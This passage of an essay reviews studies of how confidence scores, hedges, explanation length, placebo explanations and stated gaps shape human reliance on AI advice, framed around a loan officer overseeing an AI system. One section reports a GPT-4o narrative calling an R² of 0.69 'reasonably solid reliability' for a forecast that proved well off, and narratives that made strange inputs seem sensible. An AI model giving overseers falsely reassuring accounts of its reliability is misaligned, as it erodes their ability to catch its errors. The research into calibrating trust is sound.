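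People may also lean on the AI when they most need their own judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points, and they adopted the model's wrong answer more often than not. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. A bank could try something similar by having the officer assess the firm's debts before opening the chart.

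### When the score is misleading

Zhang and colleagues used accurate confidence scores, but Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested misleading ones. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the "AI" to be right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with high confidence if it was right and low confidence if it was wrong. On seven the label was reversed, and on five it was medium.

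| | Label fitted the answer | Label was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 20 points | 2 points |
| Odds of dropping a right answer for wrong advice, divided by odds of keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by odds of correcting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Misleading labels made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but they increased the likelihood of ignoring right advice even more. If stating that much of an output is unexplained has the same effect, overseers will reject many good answers.

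Everyone saw fitting and misleading labels mixed together, and the results mostly measure how strongly people followed the labels, although Fregosi and colleagues describe them as the effect of calibration. Every wrong answer with a misleading label was marked "high", and every wrong answer with a fitting label was marked "low", so grouping the wrong answers by stated confidence gives the same ratios, 0.46 for high and 0.14 for low. People rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful (2.21 out of 4, compared with 2.09), which the researchers take as a hint that they sensed the difference. If so, it didn't protect them much. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the results.

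People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the more numerous colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were in fact equally numerous, so people could go only on the AI's confidence score. The AI was right half the time, and people learned after each judgement whether theirs had been correct. Their accuracy changed as follows:

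| Confidence scores | First ten judgements | Last ten judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the researchers' measure, 44% of the people who saw reversed scores failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

An officer learning what a remainder means would be worse off than Li and Steyvers' participants, and might even start with the relationship backwards. The participants also saw about 25 wrong answers in a nine-minute session, while an officer using a system that is wrong 1% of the time would need about 2,500 decisions to see that many.

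### Hedged wording

Developers can also state doubt in words. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI system tries to pick it from 24 similar pieces and place it. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people and asked what they would do after the AI's latest move. About 36% of the moves were right. The AI's original message often repeated the person's description, and most participants couldn't see the board.

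| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

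The last column assumes 36 right moves in every 100, and counts refusing a wrong move as a right decision.

Hedges helped people almost as much as seeing the board when the researchers put them on moves they knew were wrong, which no developer could do in practice. The benefit disappeared when they placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which on these moves was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Those hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. People accepted 49% of the hedged right moves, while those who saw the same moves without hedges accepted 87%.

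These hedges reduced acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by 7 compared with the description alone, though neither difference was statistically significant. Stating an unexplained remainder that is no larger on wrong answers than on right ones would probably do similar harm.

The precise description expressed no doubt, and people thought the AI sounded just as confident with it as without it. Yet it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged, because people could compare the piece the AI described with the one they wanted.

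The wording of a hedge may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model's wrong answers misled people less when the answers began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective, and "20% unexplained" is also impersonal.

### Earnings estimates for gig drivers

Laboratory experiments like these rarely last more than half an hour and put little of people's own money at stake. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) instead gave 51 gig drivers, who carried passengers or made deliveries through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Drivers used it for seven days. One group saw average hourly and weekly earnings, and another saw daily averages instead of the weekly one. A third saw a range of low, average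 and high estimates. The last group saw the range with more cautious wording, which referred to the earnings of "a driver following this schedule" rather than what "you" would earn.

Before trying the schedule, drivers who saw ranges rated their trust in the tool at 4.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.34 for those who saw only hourly and weekly averages and 3.37 for those who saw the cautious wording. The researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible. The result instead supports the reassurance hypothesis, since putting limits on the uncertainty raised trust before drivers had any evidence of the tool's accuracy.

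But the higher trust may have been justified, because a range gives a driver more information than an average does, and the estimates were roughly right. Drivers said they earned about as much as estimated on 49% of the days they reported, more on 23% and less on 28%. An unexplained remainder is less useful to an officer for planning than a range of earnings is to a driver.

Trust and reliance also diverged. Drivers who saw ranges with cautious wording reported the lowest trust during the week, but they were 27 percentage points more likely to maintain or increase their use of the tool the next day than drivers who saw hourly and weekly averages. However, the measure counted a missed survey as a drop in reliance, the groups had only about 13 people each, and 18 of the 51 drivers did not finish the week. Drivers who lost trust in the tool may have dropped out, which would distort the comparison.

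Chen and colleagues also interviewed four drivers who had seen ranges. Three liked the ranges and said they paid particular attention to the high estimate. One of the three lost trust in the tool because the low estimate seemed too low to believe. If a developer printed "between 10% and 30% unexplained", an officer who wanted to approve the loan might also focus on one end of the range, the 10%.

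### Arguments for and against an answer

An overseer could be shown reasons why the answer might be wrong instead of a number. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting that they could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged whether a language model's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong.

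The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
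| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The figures above for wrong answers are calculated from it. People who saw traces accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong, so they accepted 27 wrong answers per 100 answers seen. Since 50 of every 100 answers were wrong, they accepted 54% of the wrong ones. The paper's precision and recall figures imply slightly higher rates for traces (55%) and summaries (52%).

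Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed the same or rose by about one point. Supporting arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. The abstract says that both made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. The figures for traces don't support this claim. Those for supporting arguments fit it better, but the increase was still much larger for right answers.

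Traces and two-sided arguments produced the same 21-point difference and the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, although the abstract also says that only two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw both sides accepted right and wrong answers alike about 7 points less often than people who saw traces. The arguments against the answer seem to have made people warier in general, which is still useful when accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as in the earlier example of a faulty system.

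All of these comparisons are uncertain because the groups were small. Each group made about 100 decisions on wrong answers, so the gap between 54% and 47% comes from about seven decisions. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 21 points fewer wrong answers accepted to 7 points more. Detecting a real seven-point difference would take about 200 people per group, or more if each person's decisions were correlated. People accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided arguments, but another experiment could easily produce a different order.

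How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to whether it helped them judge the answer. Palod and colleagues report that people found traces helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 57% of cases. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People seem to have taken an explanation they couldn't follow as a warning, though they may also have found traces harder to follow when the answer was wrong.

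Other researchers have also tried showing people reasons to doubt an answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which these reasons reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations supporting the answer did. It proposes showing reasons for doubt only when a person's trust is high, arguing that always showing them would lead to worse decisions.

### Saying where to doubt

A developer could split a single figure into several, so that overseers can see which parts of an answer are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this on 192 people, who answered eight medical questions with help from a model that got four of them right. They could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty figures, and another saw one figure for the whole answer. A third saw a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw red shading on uncertain words. Accuracy was between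 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

The single figure came closest to stating how much of an output is unexplained. It made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the model (66%, compared with 67% with no figure). Shading uncertain words raised agreement to 73%. With a figure for each step, people opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. One participant who saw these figures explained that the tool had already summarised all the key information. A detailed account of a system's uncertainty can apparently make people feel that someone has done the checking for them. Since accuracy didn't fall, though, the checks people skipped may not have been very useful.

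The step-by-step display also included arguments against the answer, like Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations, but it didn't make people reject more wrong answers. This may be because the model was often overconfident when it was wrong, so its confidence figures could lead people away from the error. The arguments may also have added less because people could look things up.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), explaining why an AI was uncertain had little effect on people's decisions. The 208 participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, each with a percentage showing how certain the AI was, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read why the AI was certain or uncertain, for instance because two documents conflicted. Another read why it had reached its verdict, and a third got no explanation.

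| | Reasons for the uncertainty | Reasons for the verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. All three used the verdicts more often when the stated certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). Both sorts of explanation, including the one about the AI's doubts, made people less likely to open all the source documents. But almost everyone opened at least some, and Warren and colleagues suggest that this access made up for differences between the explanations.

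A single number mostly raises or lowers people's trust in an answer. Specific content can also help them judge whether the answer is wrong by giving them something to compare with what they already know, as the precise descriptions did in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether teams switched to its answer, while explanations citing specific evidence from the question raised appropriate switching by 12%.

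"20% unexplained" gives the loan officer a reason to be warier but no indication of what to do next. If the officer were told "This chart does not show how the system used the broker's name," they could resubmit the application under another broker and see whether the score changes. Attribution graphs already contain some information like this, because their error nodes show which words and layers the method failed to interpret. They don't show what the model did there, so the officer would still need to test that part of the application.

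## Experiments on the length and mere presence of explanations

Printing "20% unexplained" under a chart makes the explanation longer and more technical-looking, especially if the developer adds a paragraph on what the figure means. Both changes could affect an overseer's trust, whatever the figure is. In several experiments, people trusted an AI answer more when it came with more text, so a test of stating the unexplained percentage has to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the added text.

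### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that each of a language model's answers was correct. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. Each person read 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations. Nobody saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its internal probabilities.

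In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations, which the models wrote when asked to justify their answers. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The last column of the table shows people's judgements in the second experiment when the wording matched the model's own confidence. Calibration error is in percentage points (lower is better), and a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

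| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

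People who read the ordinary explanations mostly thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions but on 85% of the 5,000 it originally answered, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been 22 points too confident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which had the largest gap, because it was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

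The second experiment used explanations of three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short explanations added a brief reason and were typically 24 to 34 words long, while long ones were typically 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reason, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The Bayes factor for the comparison between short and long explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if the extra length affected confidence as if it didn't.

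The extra words could not make an answer more accurate, because the model had chosen it before writing the explanation. They also did not appear to help readers spot wrong answers, since discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reason at all. Long explanations also contained more arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone raises confidence. It also doesn't show what a label of two or three words would do. It is more relevant to a label that comes with a paragraph of explanation, which most overseers would need.

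### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The last column of the table is the best evidence so far that telling people about a system's limits can help them. When the model's explanation began "I am not sure" for low-confidence answers and "I am sure" for high-confidence ones, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

No participant used a system that worked this way. In the experiment, each question appeared about equally often with each wording, whatever the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" ratings if the confidence was 65% or less and "sure" ratings if it was above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to get the best results from the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged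 over every pair of cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.65 instead of 0.69, and calibration error was 20 points instead of 15. Both averages are still better than the results with ordinary explanations.

The prompts also asked the models to explain why they were unsure, so some of the benefit could have come from the reasons for doubt. A third experiment, with 81 people, makes that less likely. In it, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure but kept much of the original reasoning, and the improvement was about the same.

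However, the wording people saw was unrelated to the model's confidence, so they were following it without any evidence that it was reliable. Wording that contradicted the model's confidence presumably misled them to a similar degree. Matched wording worked because the models' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy, unlike the uncertainty behind Poelitz and colleagues' hedges. Nobody has shown that a remainder would be as good a guide.

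Better judgement also didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people could give their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't raise their accuracy, just as confidence scores didn't in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The loan officer is better placed than these participants because the officer can reject a doubtful recommendation or ask the haulage firm for more documents.

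### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The answer came on its own, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

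| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gave the right answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average for right and wrong answers. It is low because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

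Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. When Theta was wrong, explanations also made people more confident (5.5 out of 7 instead of 4.9) and less likely to write a follow-up question (28% instead of 65%). If stating how much of an output is unexplained had the same effect, the officer would be less likely to ask questions when the system was wrong.

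Kim and colleagues could not separate the effect of the explanation's content from that of its length, because an answer without an explanation was a single sentence and an answer with one was a paragraph of up to 180 words. Everyone also saw both kinds of answer, which may have made the ones without explanations look suspicious. In comments afterwards, 28 people said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. An officer who saw a remainder on some charts might likewise take its absence on others as meaningful.

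Sources also added material, but they reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. People opened at least one link only 26% of the time when links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The links may have helped, or people who open links may be more careful to begin with.

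People were also warier of explanations that contradicted themselves. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of the other wrong answers. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

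Adding text doesn't always increase acceptance. Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments, for example, left overall acceptance unchanged. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)* reports that adding a mechanistic explanation to messages about the risks of using language models for health information had no clear effect on trust. The main test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071) and a second narrowly reached it (p = 0.046). The explanation had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions.

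Extra detail can mislead experts too. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) had six radiologists judge 36 lung nodules with help from an AI system that was wrong in half the cases. For a third of the cases, the radiologists saw only the system's rating of how likely the nodule was to be cancerous. For another third, they also saw its scores for features such as roundness and sharpness of outline, and for the rest they saw those scores with example images.

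The radiologists were about equally confident in the system at every level of detail when it was right, but their confidence tended to rise with more detailed explanations when it was wrong. In those wrong cases, they also diagnosed least accurately with the most detailed explanation. These results are tentative because six radiologists each judged about six wrong predictions per version, and each version was shown with different nodules. The radiologists also saw one flat image per nodule instead of the full scan they would normally use, which may have made them more willing to defer to the system. But the result resembles Han and colleagues' finding that doctors trusted an AI more when an unfaithful explanation looked medically sensible.

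### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation is text that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the output. If it raises trust as much as a real one, the extra trust can't come from what people learned. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% if told the researcher was in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to everyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. Empty reasons worked less well for larger requests, so an officer deciding on £200,000 might consider an explanation more carefully than someone at a photocopier.

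Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebo explanations with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebos and ten who saw real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

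With ten people per group, a difference of four would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebos also had some content. In one, people read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Although the reason is empty, they were still promised a better result, and the people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

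Larger experiments have had mixed results. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security payments. People found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones, but only the useful ones improved their choices. In the same researchers' experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), placebos were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebos raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

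Bad explanations can reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people picked winning and losing Eurovision songs with an AI's help, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Explanations seem to raise trust by their mere presence mainly when people have no reason to look closely or can't see anything wrong, and an officer can't see anything wrong in a label such as "20% unexplained".

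### Language models standing in for readers

The largest placebo test, reported in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), had no human participants. The researchers told two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to act as readers with little background in statistics, and collected 2,730 judgements from them. The models judged forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use over 60 weeks. They saw each forecast with some combination of Shapley values, statistics on the forecaster's past accuracy, and a plain-language narrative of up to 200 words explaining the forecast. The same two models had written the narratives.

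In the first two experiments, the models estimated which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The placebo was a narrative about a different week.

| Experiment | What the models saw with the forecast and its inputs | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing else | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| First | Shapley values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| First | Accuracy statistics | 39.2% | 3.50 |
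| First | Both | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| First | Both, with the narrative | 39.2% | 3.92 |
| Second | Both | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Second | Both, with the right narrative | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Second | Both, with another week's narrative | 45.8% | 3.90 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. In the first experiment, accuracy appeared to drop with the narrative only because unreadable responses counted as wrong. When those responses are excluded, accuracy was 47% both with and without the narrative.

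Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives inflate confidence by their mere presence, regardless of content. The first experiment gives little support for this. The Shapley values and statistics together raised confidence by 0.48, and the narrative added only 0.11, which was not significant (p = 0.62). The claim rests mainly on the second experiment, where the right narrative raised confidence by 0.14 (p = 0.0015) and the wrong one by 0.09 (p = 0.051). The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12), but that doesn't show they had the same effect.

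The results for each model weaken the claim further. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right narrative but only to 3.71 with the wrong one, which suggests that content mattered. GPT-4o's was 4.00 with either no narrative or the right one, and 4.09 with the wrong one. Narratives barely changed confidence in two further experiments, one on how a forecast would change with its inputs and one on learning from earlier examples.

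The larger effect of the numbers is more relevant to stating how much of an output is unexplained. One of the accuracy statistics was an R² of 0.69, which means that the forecasts did not account for 31% of the variation in electricity use. A stated remainder would instead measure how much of the system an explanation leaves out, but the two figures look alike to a reader. The statistics significantly raised confidence only when combined with the Shapley values, and accuracy did not significantly improve.

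One of GPT-4o's narratives made such a figure sound reassuring. It described an R² of 0.69 as a sign of "reasonably solid reliability" and suggested allowing a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours either way, but actual use that week was 33 kilowatt-hours above the forecast. If a developer had a language model write the text around "20% unexplained", the model could present the other 80% in the same way.

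The most worrying result is that the models were less likely to flag forecasts based on unfamiliar inputs when they saw a narrative. The researchers altered the household's recent electricity use so that it was far too low for winter or far too high for summer, then generated new forecasts and narratives from the altered figures. When asked to judge reliability, the models flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative but only 15% with one. The narratives described the strange inputs as if they made sense.

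Almost all of this effect came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of these forecasts without a narrative and 29% with one. GPT-4o flagged 5% and 1%, so it had little room to get worse. DeepSeek-R1 also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary weeks when it had the narrative (3% instead of 10%), which suggests that narratives made it less likely to flag forecasts in general. The models' confidence ratings barely changed, so a study that measured only confidence would have missed the effect. This test had no placebo, so it can't show whether the damage came from the narratives' content or their mere presence.

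These results can't establish how people would react. The 2,730 judgements came from only two models, which is more like testing two readers repeatedly than testing thousands of readers. A model's confidence rating is also a number it produces on request, and GPT-4o's was usually 4. A busy officer might skip a 200-word narrative that a model processes in full, or might recognise an absurd electricity reading from experience. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be more easily swayed by fluent text than models are, but say only experiments with people can settle this. Both models were also old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, and newer ones might notice the altered figures.

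### Equally long text without the number

Testing a stated remainder against a chart with nothing written underneath would mix up several effects. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation, and the same approach would work here. Each of these sentences has nine words:

| Sentence under the chart | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "This chart shows how the system reached its score." | Text |
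| "This chart comes from version 2.0 of the software." | Text and a technical-looking number |
| "This chart leaves part of the system's score unexplained." | Text and an admission |
| "This chart leaves 20% of the system's score unexplained." | Text, an admission and a measurement |

Each person should see only one version, because participants in Kim and colleagues' study became suspicious when an explanation they had seen elsewhere was missing. Researchers should also check beforehand that the first two sentences contain no promises, unlike one of the placebos in the nutrition app.

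The choice of comparison could reverse the conclusion. Suppose officers approve 40% of wrong recommendations with no text under the chart, 46% with a neutral sentence, and 43% with an equally long sentence stating that 20% is unexplained. Stating the unexplained share seems to reassure people when compared with no text, but it lowers approval relative to the neutral sentence, so the reassurance comes from the presence of a sentence and the statement itself works as a warning. Detecting the three-point difference between the two sentences would take about 4,300 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group, nearly three times as many as for the five-point difference in the earlier example.

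## How people treat stated gaps outside AI

Psychologists have tested how people respond to incomplete lists of causes, like those engineers and doctors work from, and to the margins of error that statisticians publish. These experiments are only a partial guide to the effect of stating "20% unexplained", because they mostly asked people to judge the size of a gap, while the loan officer already knows the size and has to judge what might be in it.

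### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how something could fail. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested one for a car that won't start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the whole tree, while others saw it with three of the named branches missing.

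People who saw the whole tree put about 8 failures in 100 under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. People whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14 there and divided the rest among the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" rose only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

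Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three of the possible reasons in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of causes they can't see. The branch names may be ambiguous, so that someone files a starter-motor fault under "battery" when there is no better place for it. Or people may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes.

The third reason isn't obviously a mistake. A competent engineer drawing a tree leaves out causes that seem unimportant, so "all other problems" probably does contain only rare ones. The experimenters broke that convention by hiding common causes. But a loan officer who applied the same reasoning to an AI explanation would often be wrong, because a sparse autoencoder or transcoder leaves out whatever it failed to reconstruct, which may be important.

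Stating how much is unexplained corrects one error that the car experiment revealed. An officer who reads "20% unexplained" can't assume that the gap is only 5%. But the officer still has to judge how likely that 20% is to contain a fault, and may underrate a fault that nobody has described, just as the mechanics underrated starter motor faults that weren't listed.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler offered a general account of such errors in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge the probability of a description rather than of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, then

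judged probability of A = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The theory's main assumption is that a general description such as "an accident" usually gets less support than the same description with its possibilities listed, such as "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident". Listing the possibilities, which is called unpacking, reminds people of ones they had forgotten and draws attention to the others.

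Suppose the loan officer knows a system has a serious fault and wonders whether the fault is in the explained part or the remainder. The support figures below are invented.

| | Remainder packed | Remainder unpacked |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a fault in the explained part | 6 | 6 |
| Support for a fault in the remainder | "Something unexplained": 2 | The broker's name: 2; an odd combination of inputs: 2; the wording of the application: 1; anything else: 1 |
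| Judged chance that the fault is in the remainder | 2 / 8 = 25% | 6 / 12 = 50% |
| Chance of a fault after a clean inspection | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The last row uses the formula from the first section, where the officer should approve only if the chance of a fault is below 4.8%. The officer would approve with the packed remainder and reject with the unpacked one, even though the system, the explanation and the 20% are the same. The theory doesn't show which decision is right, because that depends on where the faults are, and listing possibilities doesn't reveal this.

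Tversky and Koehler also found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by less when they judge frequencies rather than probabilities. An officer might therefore do better with the question "Of 100 faulty systems, how many have the fault in the unexplained part?" That wording probably won't remove the problem, since the car experiment also asked for frequencies.

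### Doctors and unlisted diagnoses

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 junior doctors at Stanford, whose job includes considering what else could be wrong with a patient. The doctors were asked about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease added. Each doctor's probabilities had to add up to 100%.

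The first two columns of figures below show the average answers. The last two show what the doctors would have answered if they had given every item on their list an equal share.

| | Short list | Long list | Equal shares, short list | Equal shares, long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% | 33% | 17% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% | 33% | 17% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% | 33% | 67% |

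Doctors with the short list rated "everything else" 19 points less likely than doctors whose list named three of the possibilities it covered. All of them presumably knew about appendicitis, so even experts may underrate a familiar possibility when it isn't listed.

The equal shares suggest another explanation. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that people start by dividing the probability equally among the listed items and then adjust too little. The answers to the long list are almost exactly what this would produce. The short list fits less well, because the doctors gave "none of the above" half the total rather than a third, so they did allow for it being a larger category.

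If overseers start from equal shares, redesigning the chart could change how much they worry about the remainder. With three named inputs and an "unexplained" bar, the officer would start by assigning a quarter of the possible faults to the remainder. With nine named inputs, the officer would assign it a tenth, and would put the chance of a fault after a clean inspection at 2.1% instead of 3.5%. Fischhoff and colleagues saw something similar in the car experiment, where splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. The printed 20% might prevent this by giving the officer a better starting point, but nobody has tested this.

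Unpacking can also lead people to overestimate a risk. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%, although only one outcome could happen, and each average was higher than the published frequency. If a developer listed ten things that might be in the remainder and asked the officer to judge each one separately, the total could be far too high.

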